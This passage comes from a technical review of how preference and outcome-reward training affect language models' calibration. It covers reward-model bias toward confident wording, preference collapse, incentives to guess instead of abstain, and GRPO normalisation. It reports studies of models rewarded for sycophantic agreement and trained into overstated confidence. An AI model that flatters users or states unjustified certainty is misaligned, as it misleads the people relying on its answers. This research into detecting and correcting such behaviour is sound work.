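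If a preference for familiar answers adds α log π₀(y) to the reward, the target distribution contains the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α equal to β, a reference split of 70–30 becomes 84–16, whichever answer is right. A temperature of 1 + α/β would reverse this exactly. Kadavath and colleagues' correction with a temperature of 2.5 would therefore fit a familiarity bias with α = 1.5β, but it would fit the error-free labelers of the poets example equally well, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

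### Rewarding a number

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether such biases reach the trained model. It compared the confidence that public models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The preference-trained versions gave mostly high scores, while the earlier versions spread their scores more widely.

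To see whether reward models were responsible, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response of each pair is labeled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). They added an instruction asking for a confidence score, and appended a random score to each response: 7 to 10 for high confidence, 0 to 3 for low. One reward model, ArmoRM, gave these results:

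| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no scores | Prefers the rejected response in 8% of pairs |
| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | Prefers the rejected response in 59% |
| The same chosen response, high against low | Prefers high confidence in 97% |
| The same rejected response, high against low | Prefers high confidence in 87% |

The last row matters most because high confidence in a good response may be deserved. However, a rejected response is only worse than its partner, not necessarily wrong. All 15 models in the full test favored high confidence on both chosen and rejected responses, some only slightly. The bias was weaker without the instruction asking for a score. In that case, ArmoRM preferred high confidence on rejected responses only 53% of the time, and StableLM 2 favored low confidence throughout.

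A bias of this kind should raise stated confidence and also make it worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model initially says "sure" on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. If the reward model scores "sure" half a point higher regardless of the answer, then at β = 0.1 the odds of saying it rise by a factor of 148. Under the target, the model says "sure" on 99.8% of right answers and 99.0% of wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.504. Little of the ranking remains because a written statement offers only a few levels of confidence and nearly every answer now receives the top one. The penalized optimum for answer probability, by contrast, left the ranking of two-answer questions intact.

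### Changing the reward and keeping the algorithm

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In PPO-M, they fine-tuned the reward model on copies of each response with high and low scores attached, minimizing

−log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) ).

This trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better responses and below it on worse ones, without correctness labels. Before the correction, the reward model used for Llama scored high confidence above low confidence on 94% of rejected responses. After the correction, it did so on 38%.

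PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of earlier rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r̂ + 2 (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

A response one point above average gains 0.8 for a confidence of 0.9, and a response one point below average loses 0.8.

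They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested stated confidence on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaging their twelve results for each model gives:

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
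| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same prompts and algorithm and differ only in the reward model. PPO-M has the lower ECE in all 24 tests, which is good evidence that the content of the reward affects stated confidence.

The evidence that ordinary preference training does the damage is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO has higher ECE than the supervised model, but for Llama it is lower in 9 of the 12 tests. This is partly because accuracy rose, from 55% to 74% on one set of math problems, so high confidence was more often justified. The harm is clearer when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask for a confidence score, so that stated confidence can affect the uncorrected reward model's scores. Llama's ECE is then higher than the supervised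 model's in 9 of the 12 tests, and its AUROC drops close to 0.5, as expected from the calculation above. Mistral changes much less, possibly because its KL coefficient was five times as large (0.05 against 0.01), its learning rate was a fifth as high, or its reward model was different.

Besides removing a bias, the corrections reward the model for low confidence on poor responses, which ordinary feedback never did. The improvement over the supervised model therefore doesn't measure how much harm the original bias had caused. Neither correction makes the model's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC only returns to about its starting level.

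PPO-C's reward is not a proper scoring rule either. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so its expected value is highest at s = 1 when the response's expected score is above average, and at s = 0 otherwise. A model that fully maximized this reward would never state an intermediate confidence such as 60%. PPO-C's good calibration in these experiments must therefore be partly due to training that stopped short of that optimum, or to the penalty that kept the model from reaching it.

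Results from the DPO version were more surprising, and suggest that preference training has no fixed effect on stated confidence. Ordinary DPO left Mistral's average ECE almost unchanged at 0.362. Further DPO on the chosen and rejected responses in the new dataset, without the confidence terms in the loss, lowered it to 0.283, so more preference training improved stated calibration. Adding the confidence terms lowered ECE to 0.224 and raised average AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63, although ECE on the science questions was worse than with the extra data alone.

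Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report another case where only the reward changed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a learned preference reward, with β at 0.02, and in some runs subtracted a penalty for length. With the plain preference reward, the model's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With the length penalty, answers became shorter, but confidence rose and accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure moving from one flawed signal of quality to another that correlates with it. The penalty may also have discouraged hedging, since hedges make answers longer.

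A simple account based on biased reward models does not easily explain the plain run. That run used the same Skywork reward model that leads the benchmark and that Fein and colleagues found to prefer unhedged wrong answers, yet 600 steps of training against it did not raise stated confidence. Leng's ordinary PPO runs gave similar results. A reward model's bias may matter little until the training prompts, or another term in the reward, create an incentive for the model to change how it expresses confidence.

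### An experiment on rewarding agreement

Preference training is also a suspected source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy harms the calibration of a model's answer probabilities. It compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the released model, the model after supervised training on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and the model after 750 steps of GRPO. In the GRPO prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to agree. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely".

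On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the results were:

| Model | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Supervised training | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreement | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The increase of 0.006 over the released model has a p-value of 0.38, and the difference from supervised training has a p-value of 0.41. If the reward had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up about 40% of the time, so the "collapse" in the title is still a hypothesis. Sahoo calls the change directional and estimates that detecting it reliably would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

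The experiment is not strong evidence against an effect either. Sahoo reports no rate of sycophancy after training, so the reward may not have made the model sycophantic. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled cases. The scoring rule matched keywords, and the correction Sahoo quotes contains none of the listed disagreement words, so it would apparently have earned 0.2 instead of −1. The reward also targeted wording, while the test measured the probabilities of answer letters. And the reward came from a written rule, not from human preferences.

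### Preference collapse

Preference training can distort answer probabilities even without biased wording. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. In their opening example, 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response's reward is higher by log(51/49), or 0.04 points. Without a penalty, the model that maximizes expected reward gives the first response every time, so its responses no longer reflect the preference of the other 49%. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this kind of outcome preference collapse.

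The 51–49 case assumes no KL penalty, and adding one makes the target less extreme. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the target is about 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

With the penalty, the reference model becomes a second source of distortion. At β = 1, the formula that Slocum and colleagues derived simply multiplies a response's reference probability by the share of people who prefer it, before normalization. Suppose people prefer the first response 70–30 and the reference model favors it 80–20. Then

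0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90,

and the trained model favors it about 90–10, which is more lopsided than either source. If the reference model had instead favored the second response 80–20, the result would be about 37–63, against the majority. For two responses, the target matches people's preferences at β = 1 only if the reference model is even between them. Replacing the KL divergence with others from the same broad family doesn't remove the problem.

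The 90–10 split may be too confident, depending on whether the two sources are independent. If the reference model's 80% is a calibrated probability, and the 70% behaves like one vote from an independent judge who is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule also gives 90%. But labelers and language models learn much of what they know from the same culture and texts. When the preference only repeats what the reference model already contained, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. This happened in the poets example, where the preference reward at β = 1 raised a justified 0.60 to 0.78.

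Xiao, Li and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of matching strength, so that the model maximizes E[r(y) − log π(y)]. At the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces people's preferences exactly under the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, they apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, to keep the trained model from writing nonsense. This reduced a measure of the mismatch between the model and people's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The average length of the Llama responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

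Preference matching helps to separate the two explanations. It would restore perfect calibration in the original poets example, where preferences follow the truth, so the error there comes from maximization. In the version with uninformed labelers, it would leave the model 85% confident and right 60% of the time. That remaining error comes from the content of the feedback. Preference collapse occurs even with a perfect reward model, so it also comes from maximization, and it supports the common-cause view better than the view that preference feedback does its own damage.

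### From preferences to multiple-choice questions

Xiao, Hou and colleagues connect preference collapse to calibration. They argue that a model trained to favor one response of each pair too strongly will also favor one option too strongly in new pairs, and then in multiple-choice questions, where it will put nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: a Tulu version of Llama 3.1, Vicuna, OLMo 2 and Mistral. Their ECE on a mixture of general, medical and science questions ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%. The proposed repair is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 such questions, with a cross-entropy loss on the answer. It reduced ECE to between 2.39% and 6.51%, with slightly higher accuracy and little change in how often a judge preferred the models' responses. Temperature scaling alone reduced ECE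 to between 5.98% and 11.26%. On questions from a different test, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the four models.

These results show that overconfidence occurs in preference-trained models and that cross-entropy training can remove it. They don't show that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, and training on it should reduce overconfidence from almost any source. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also measured how often each model ranks the preferred response of a pair higher, but not by how much, so the results don't show whether models with more severe collapse were also worse calibrated.

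The choice of models adds to the difficulty. Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose models that were notably badly calibrated and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. They count Vicuna as trained with RLHF, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that description is complete, one of the four models became overconfident without any preference training of its own.

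The responses in the two settings also differ in length. When Xiao, Li and colleagues compared pairs of full-length responses, the reference model's relative probabilities were already close to 0 or 1 in most cases, probably because a longer text has a much lower probability than a shorter one. Answer letters are all one token long, so differences in length can't produce extreme probabilities there. A direct test would train two copies of one supervised model on the same preferences, one with the standard objective and one with preference matching, and compare their ECE on the same questions. The 2024 experiments use both objectives but measure agreement with preferences, while the 2025 experiments measure calibration but start from finished models.

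### How much the content of the reward explains

A defender of the common cause can accept nearly all of this evidence. A taste for confident wording, a length penalty and a corrected reward model all change the reward r, but training maximizes the same objective in each case. That objective also determines how much a given bias matters. Suppose labelers' dislike of hedging lowers the reward for a hedged answer by 0.2 points, and the reference model hedges half the time. A model that matched the labelers' preferences would give the unhedged answer 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the model that maximizes the KL-penalized reward gives it 88% of the time. On this account, the feedback determines which way the model errs, but most of the error's size comes from maximization.

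The reply is right about the mechanics, but some choice of r will produce almost any behavior, including the better calibration that followed from PPO-M. The shared objective alone therefore doesn't predict which way stated confidence will move. It makes a real prediction only when the reward contains no relevant bias. In that case, it predicts calibration loss in answer probabilities, as in the original poets example, but no inflation of stated confidence. If two responses give the same answer and differ only in saying "80%" or "95%", and the reward treats them alike, the target keeps the odds the reference model gave them. Stated confidence is therefore inflated at the penalized optimum only if the reward favors inflated statements, directly or through a correlated feature such as brevity.

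## The view that outcome rewards do their own damage

A program that checks answers scores only the final answer, not the confidence of the wording around it, so the biases of labelers and reward models can't explain overconfidence after outcome training. The case against outcome rewards starts from the fact that "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### Guessing costs nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a grader that gives only 0 or 1, and always gives 0 for abstaining. The paper shows that abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score. In the example of the poets' birthplaces, naming the capital scores 0.6 on average, naming the port scores 0.1, and "I don't know" scores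 0. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 on average.

Their argument concerns the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular ones they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The same problem arises in training when the reward comes from the same kind of check. In a GRPO group with two right answers, three wrong ones and three replies of "I don't know", the wrong answers and the abstentions all have an advantage of about −0.6, so the update discourages honest abstentions as much as mistakes.

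A different scoring rule would remove the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the prompt. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Naming the capital then scores −0.6 on average, and abstaining is better. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0.

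*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, illustrates the incentive with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

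The 2026 paper also tests a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Because these models went through several kinds of training, their overconfidence can't be attributed to one reward.

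This argument doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A checker that reads only the final answer ignores doubt rather than punishing it, so "37" and "probably 37, but I'm not sure" get the same score. The incentive explains why a model would stop abstaining, but not why it would write "95%" or put a probability of 0.99 on one answer. The written percentage doesn't affect the reward, so it can drift in either direction. Explaining the concentration of answer probability requires the further step of maximizing expected reward.

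### What happens to refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the part that the incentive does explain. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, using PPO and a 0-or-1 reward for correctness. They then asked the models unanswerable questions, such as math problems with a key fact missing and factual questions like where all aliens live, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

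After training, refusal rates were below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and 16% in the other. In some cases, training cut the refusal rate by more than 80%.

In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 73% of unanswerable math problems, up from 1%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 75%, up from 0%. Qwen2.5-7B also refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although the training problems were all math. The smallest model's refusal rate on the math problems hardly changed. Accuracy on ordinary problems changed by between +2 and −5 points on four tests and fell by up to 10 points on a fifth, which has only 40 problems. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that training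 a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not hurt its other abilities.

Both sets of runs maximized expected reward with the same algorithm, so the difference between them must come from the questions and which answers were rewarded. This is the clearest evidence that the content of an outcome reward itself damages calibration.

However, this repair rewards refusal only when no answer exists. If the model gives probability u to the question being unanswerable and probability c to its best answer being right, refusing earns u on average and answering earns c. On an answerable but very hard problem, with u = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the model still gets more reward on average by guessing, even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. The new reward therefore teaches a model to recognize unanswerable questions, but not to refuse when it doubts its own answer to an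 answerable one.

A model that learns to abstain becomes less calibrated under the definition in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, which compares the model's probabilities for whole texts with how often such texts occur in the training data. A base model can match that distribution by inventing plausible birthdays, but a model that declines to invent them can't. The paper concludes that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense. ECE covers only the answers a model gives, so abstaining from bad guesses doesn't worsen it.

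### How far confidence rises

Ma and colleagues measured the model's confidence while training Qwen3-8B on the same collection of math problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They describe these last two figures in the text as results on AIME24, a set of competition problems from 2024, but their results table lists them as averages over five math tests. On AIME24 alone, this ECE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

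Confidence here means the probability of the entire response, defined as the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A response of a thousand tokens would need an average token probability of about 0.9999 for the product to reach 0.88, so the reported figures are more likely to be averages over tokens. If so, they measure how predictable the text is from one word to the next, and there is little reason to expect that to match the chance of a right answer.

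The starting point was poor too. Qwen3-8B is a finished model whose developers had already post-trained it, not a base model fresh from pre-training. Averaging the results on the five tests gives:

| Reading | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfident bins only | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Response probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
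| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both stated confidence and response probability because accuracy rose by 11 points. The overconfidence measure also fell for stated confidence. Only the response probability results support the claim that GRPO made overconfidence worse, and they are inconsistent. As defined, the overconfidence measure sums some of the terms in ECE, so it can't exceed ECE. But after GRPO it is 0.362, while ECE is 0.263. The measure may be an average over only the overconfident bins. In that case, the rise means that answers in those bins became more overconfident, not that more answers fell into them.

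The confidence curve raises a similar problem because it conflicts with the reported ECE. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME24, ECE would have to be at least 0.55, but the table reports 0.370. The curve must describe different answers or a different calculation. The rise in confidence during training is credible, but the size of the resulting calibration loss is much less certain.

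AUROC avoids these difficulties because it depends only on ranking. It fell slightly for response probability and dropped close to 0.5 for stated confidence, as one would expect if nothing in the reward ties stated confidence to correctness. But outcome training doesn't always destroy information about errors. In parallel experiments on programming tasks, AUROC rose on all three tests after GRPO, on one of them from 0.659 to 0.788.

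Ma and colleagues concluded that GRPO had distorted the model's internal representation, because their attempt to repair its calibration after training failed. They had trained a small network to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token probabilities, and it performed poorly. But the network's average AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 of the plain response probability, so the token probabilities contained information about correctness that the network failed to extract. They also report no such network for the model before GRPO, so their results don't show that the repair would have worked any better then.

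### Does accuracy conflict with calibration?

Besides the collapse theorem discussed earlier, Ma and colleagues prove that, in an overconfident model, the direction of training that raises accuracy opposes the direction that improves calibration. They use this to explain why rewards with a calibration term tend to reduce accuracy.

Each response to a question is right or wrong and has some level of confidence. Training for accuracy moves probability from wrong responses to right ones. If the right ones tend to have higher confidence, this also raises the model's average confidence on the question. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average, so accuracy and calibration conflict. In the proof, the size of the conflict is proportional to the covariance between correctness and confidence, which the theorem assumes is positive.

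That assumption is plausible but stronger than it sounds, because it concerns different responses to the same question. A model can have a high AUROC just because it is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, even if it cannot tell its good attempts at a question from its bad ones.

A more serious problem is that the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target while the model is being trained to raise it. Write a for the model's accuracy on the question, and φ₁ and φ₀ for the average confidence of its right and wrong responses. A small step of the kind the proof considers (a natural-gradient step, which measures distance by the change in the output distribution) has two effects:

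- accuracy rises in proportion to a(1 − a);
- average confidence rises in proportion to a(1 − a)(φ₁ − φ₀).

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so φ₁ − φ₀ can't exceed 1, and confidence can't rise faster than accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.6, φ₁ = 0.95 and φ₀ = 0.85, the average confidence is 0.91. A step that raises accuracy by 0.024 raises confidence by only 0.0024, so the gap shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.29. Once the target can move, a step toward accuracy never widens the gap in an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears. This is consistent with the table, where ECE fell as accuracy rose.

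Overconfidence can still grow in a way the proof doesn't cover. The proof assumes that the confidence of each response stays fixed and that training changes only how often each response occurs. But when confidence comes from the model's own output distribution, training also raises the confidence of the responses it favors. This sharpening makes the model overconfident on new questions, where accuracy may barely improve. The same process made the model certain of the capital in the poets example, so it results from maximizing expected reward, not from rewarding correctness in particular.

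### A token that copies a conclusion

The reading of confidence matters even more when a model reasons before it answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, took it from a single token, the one that states the final decision. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks: multiple-choice questions about common sense and classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. For each task they trained one copy of the model with cross-entropy on the right label and another with GRPO, on the same 500 examples. The averages over the three model sizes were:

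| Test | Starting accuracy / ECE | Supervised accuracy / ECE | GRPO accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75% / 0.226 | 76% / 0.074 | 80% / 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 86% / 0.123 | 87% / 0.046 | 91% / 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79% / 0.193 | 86% / 0.042 | 89% / 0.113 |
| XSTest (not in training) | 80% / 0.189 | 83% / 0.090 | 85% / 0.153 |

GRPO was more accurate than supervised training in 11 of the 12 separate comparisons, but supervised training had the lower ECE in all 12. GRPO had a lower ECE than the starting model in every comparison. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute that improvement to higher accuracy, since nearly all of the smallest model's confidences stayed close to 1 (they plot only that model). In these experiments, then, outcome training left existing overconfidence uncorrected but did not create it.

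To find out where the overconfidence came from, they sampled 64 responses to each training question from the starting models. Depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses. They then replaced a model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that ended in a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability very close to 1. The decision token evidently copies a conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

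The rules of probability show what such a token misses. The overall chance that the model gives an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning),

where the sum runs over all the lines of reasoning it might produce. If 70% of its attempts argue for "safe" and 30% for "unsafe", and the decision token follows the argument with probability 0.99, every single response will show a confidence of 0.99. Yet the model calls the prompt safe only about 70% of the time. Its doubt lies in the differences between attempts, and only repeated sampling would reveal it. The decision token therefore can't show whether GRPO made the attempts agree with one another more than their accuracy justified.

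It also makes the comparison with supervised training less direct. The supervised models responded with only a decision token, so all their uncertainty had to appear in that token's probability. The GRPO models reasoned first and could settle on an answer before reaching the decision token, so its probability could miss their earlier uncertainty. The two copies therefore differed both in training loss and in when their confidence was measured. Measuring agreement among samples from both, or training the supervised copy on written reasoning, would separate these two effects.

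Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because the starting model produces no well-calibrated responses for it to reinforce. That is only part of the reason, because a correctness reward wouldn't favor such responses even if they existed. Two responses that reach the right decision earn the same reward, whether the decision token had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. And where the reasoning usually points to the right answer, the model earns more reward on average if its decision token follows the reasoning more reliably. When Yaldiz and colleagues added a cross-entropy term for the decision token alone, ECE fell below the GRPO level in all 12 comparisons, so the token's probability can reflect uncertainty if the loss encourages this.

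### When the algorithm spoils a good score

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that a reward that scores confidence properly fixes calibration with some algorithms but not others. This suggests that the fault doesn't lie only in rewards that ignore confidence. In their task, a model states the probability q that an event will happen. It earns log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. This logarithmic score, which also underlies cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule.

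They compared GRPO with PPO and with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same question but doesn't divide the result. One test used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". The other had Qwen3-4B predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells, and used laboratory results as the outcomes.

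| Algorithm | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: AUROC | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four were about equally accurate when a prediction above 0.5 counted as "yes". In the simulation, GRPO ended up predicting 0.99, the highest available probability, for every category with a true rate above 0.5, and 0.01, the lowest, for every category with a true rate below 0.5. The ECE of 0.239 is what this rounding should produce. If the true rates are spread evenly, those above 0.5 average 0.75, and a prediction of 0.99 misses that average by 0.24.

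The cause is the division by the group's standard deviation, and a short calculation shows why. Let the event have a true probability p, and let the model's predictions cluster around q with a small spread s. A prediction slightly above the center, by an amount d, earns about d/q more than average if the event happens and d/(1 − q) less if it doesn't. Without the division, its expected advantage is

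p × d/q − (1 − p) × d/(1 − q) = d × (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so training pulls the predictions toward the true probability.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. That is about s/q if the event happens and s/(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the factors containing q cancel:

p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1) × d/s.

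The pull no longer depends on q. If p is 0.7, higher predictions have a positive expected advantage whether the cluster is at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95, so the predictions drift all the way to the top of the scale. If p is below one half, they drift to the bottom.

The proof that Bereket and Leskovec give is more general. For large groups, they approximate GRPO's expected advantage by

p × (r₁ − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε),

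where r is the reward for a prediction, μ and σ are the average and the typical standard deviation of rewards in the group, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark whether the event happened. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Putting in the values for a tight cluster and ignoring ε gives (2p − 1) × d/s, so the two calculations agree. They stop at the general formula and explore its consequences by simulation. There the bias is nearly absent while predictions are spread evenly over the whole scale. It appears once they begin to cluster, even around the true probability, and grows as they become more extreme.

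They find the same pattern with the Brier score and suspect that it holds for strictly proper scoring rules in general, because such rules are strictly concave. The cancellation suggests a simpler reason. The division removes the steepness of any smooth score that rises with q when the event happens and falls when it doesn't, leaving only the score's direction. The result is linear in q, like the PPO-C reward, and so favors one end of the scale.

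Stopping early would have limited the damage in the gene experiment. GRPO's reward on held-out data began to drop early in the run, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the predictions would end up.

This does not make the division the main cause of overconfidence in ordinary outcome training. In the version of the poets example with two possible birthplaces, the capital is right with probability p and the model names it with probability π. With a plain correctness reward, the expected advantage of naming the capital is (2p − 1)(1 − π) without the division and, in a large group, (2p − 1)√((1 − π)/π) with it. If p is above one half, both stay positive until π reaches 1, so the model becomes fully confident either way, but sooner with the division. At π = 0.99, the division makes the expected advantage ten times as large. It changes the model's final confidence only when the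 reward would otherwise have led to calibrated predictions.

### Which of these mechanisms need a checker?

The mechanisms have different sources, and none of them is confined to outcome training.

| Mechanism | Source | Could it occur in preference training? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer | Reward | Yes, if labelers or the reward model mark abstentions down |
| Confidence rises along with the rewarded behavior | Objective | Yes, if preferred responses carry higher confidence |
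| The decision token copies the reasoning | How the model writes, and where researchers read its confidence | Yes, if the model reasons before it answers |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Algorithm | Yes with GRPO, no with standard PPO or DPO |

The last row could matter more for preference training than it first appears. Suppose the responses in a GRPO group are equally good, except that half of them hedge and lose 0.01 points for it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the direct responses an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1, the same as if hedging had lost them a full point. Real responses differ in many other ways, which increase the standard deviation and weaken the effect. That may be why stated confidence didn't change when Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO against a plain preference reward.

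The incentive to guess has the best claim to being a fault of outcome rewards, but it depends on the scores and not on who gives them. Let a right answer earn r, a wrong one w and an abstention k, with r greater than w. Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above

(k − w) / (r − w).

A plain checker scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer (k = w), so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Labelers can score abstaining higher than a wrong answer. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, as summarized in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, rank a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would put the threshold at one half.

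Labelers who can't check the facts may encourage guessing more than a correctness checker does. They may rate a convincing wrong answer nearly as high as a right one, and an abstention below both. The confidence threshold for answering is then negative, so the model gains by guessing even when it is sure to be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models do penalize abstention, as benchmarks do, and Fein and colleagues measured a bias against hedged answers, which is consistent with this. However, the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false statement, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A preference reward may encourage or discourage guessing, depending on what the labelers know, but a plain correctness reward never discourages it.

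## Does the reverse-KL penalty cause the loss or limit it?

If the reference model is well calibrated, the reverse-KL penalty should limit calibration loss, because it discourages the model from moving away from that reference. Supporters of the common-cause view often blame maximizing reward "under a reverse-KL penalty", which makes the penalty sound like part of the problem. The confusion arises because the training objective contains two reverse-KL divergences, which pull the model toward different distributions.

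### Two divergences in one objective

The penalty β D(π ‖ π₀) pulls the model π back toward the reference model π₀. The other divergence appears when the objective is rewritten as a constant minus β D(π ‖ π*), as in the derivation of the exact solution, where π* is the target distribution, the reference model reweighted by the reward. Maximizing the objective therefore minimizes the reverse KL toward π*, which pulls the model toward a distribution that is usually overconfident.

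Researchers who blame reverse KL for concentration often mean the pull toward π*. They argue that reverse KL is mode-seeking, so a model that cannot match a target with several peaks will settle on one of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by fitting two kinds of model to a target with two peaks. The first was a bell curve with only its center and width adjustable. As textbooks describe, reverse KL put it on one peak and forward KL stretched it across both. The second model had a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, and it matched both peaks with either KL.

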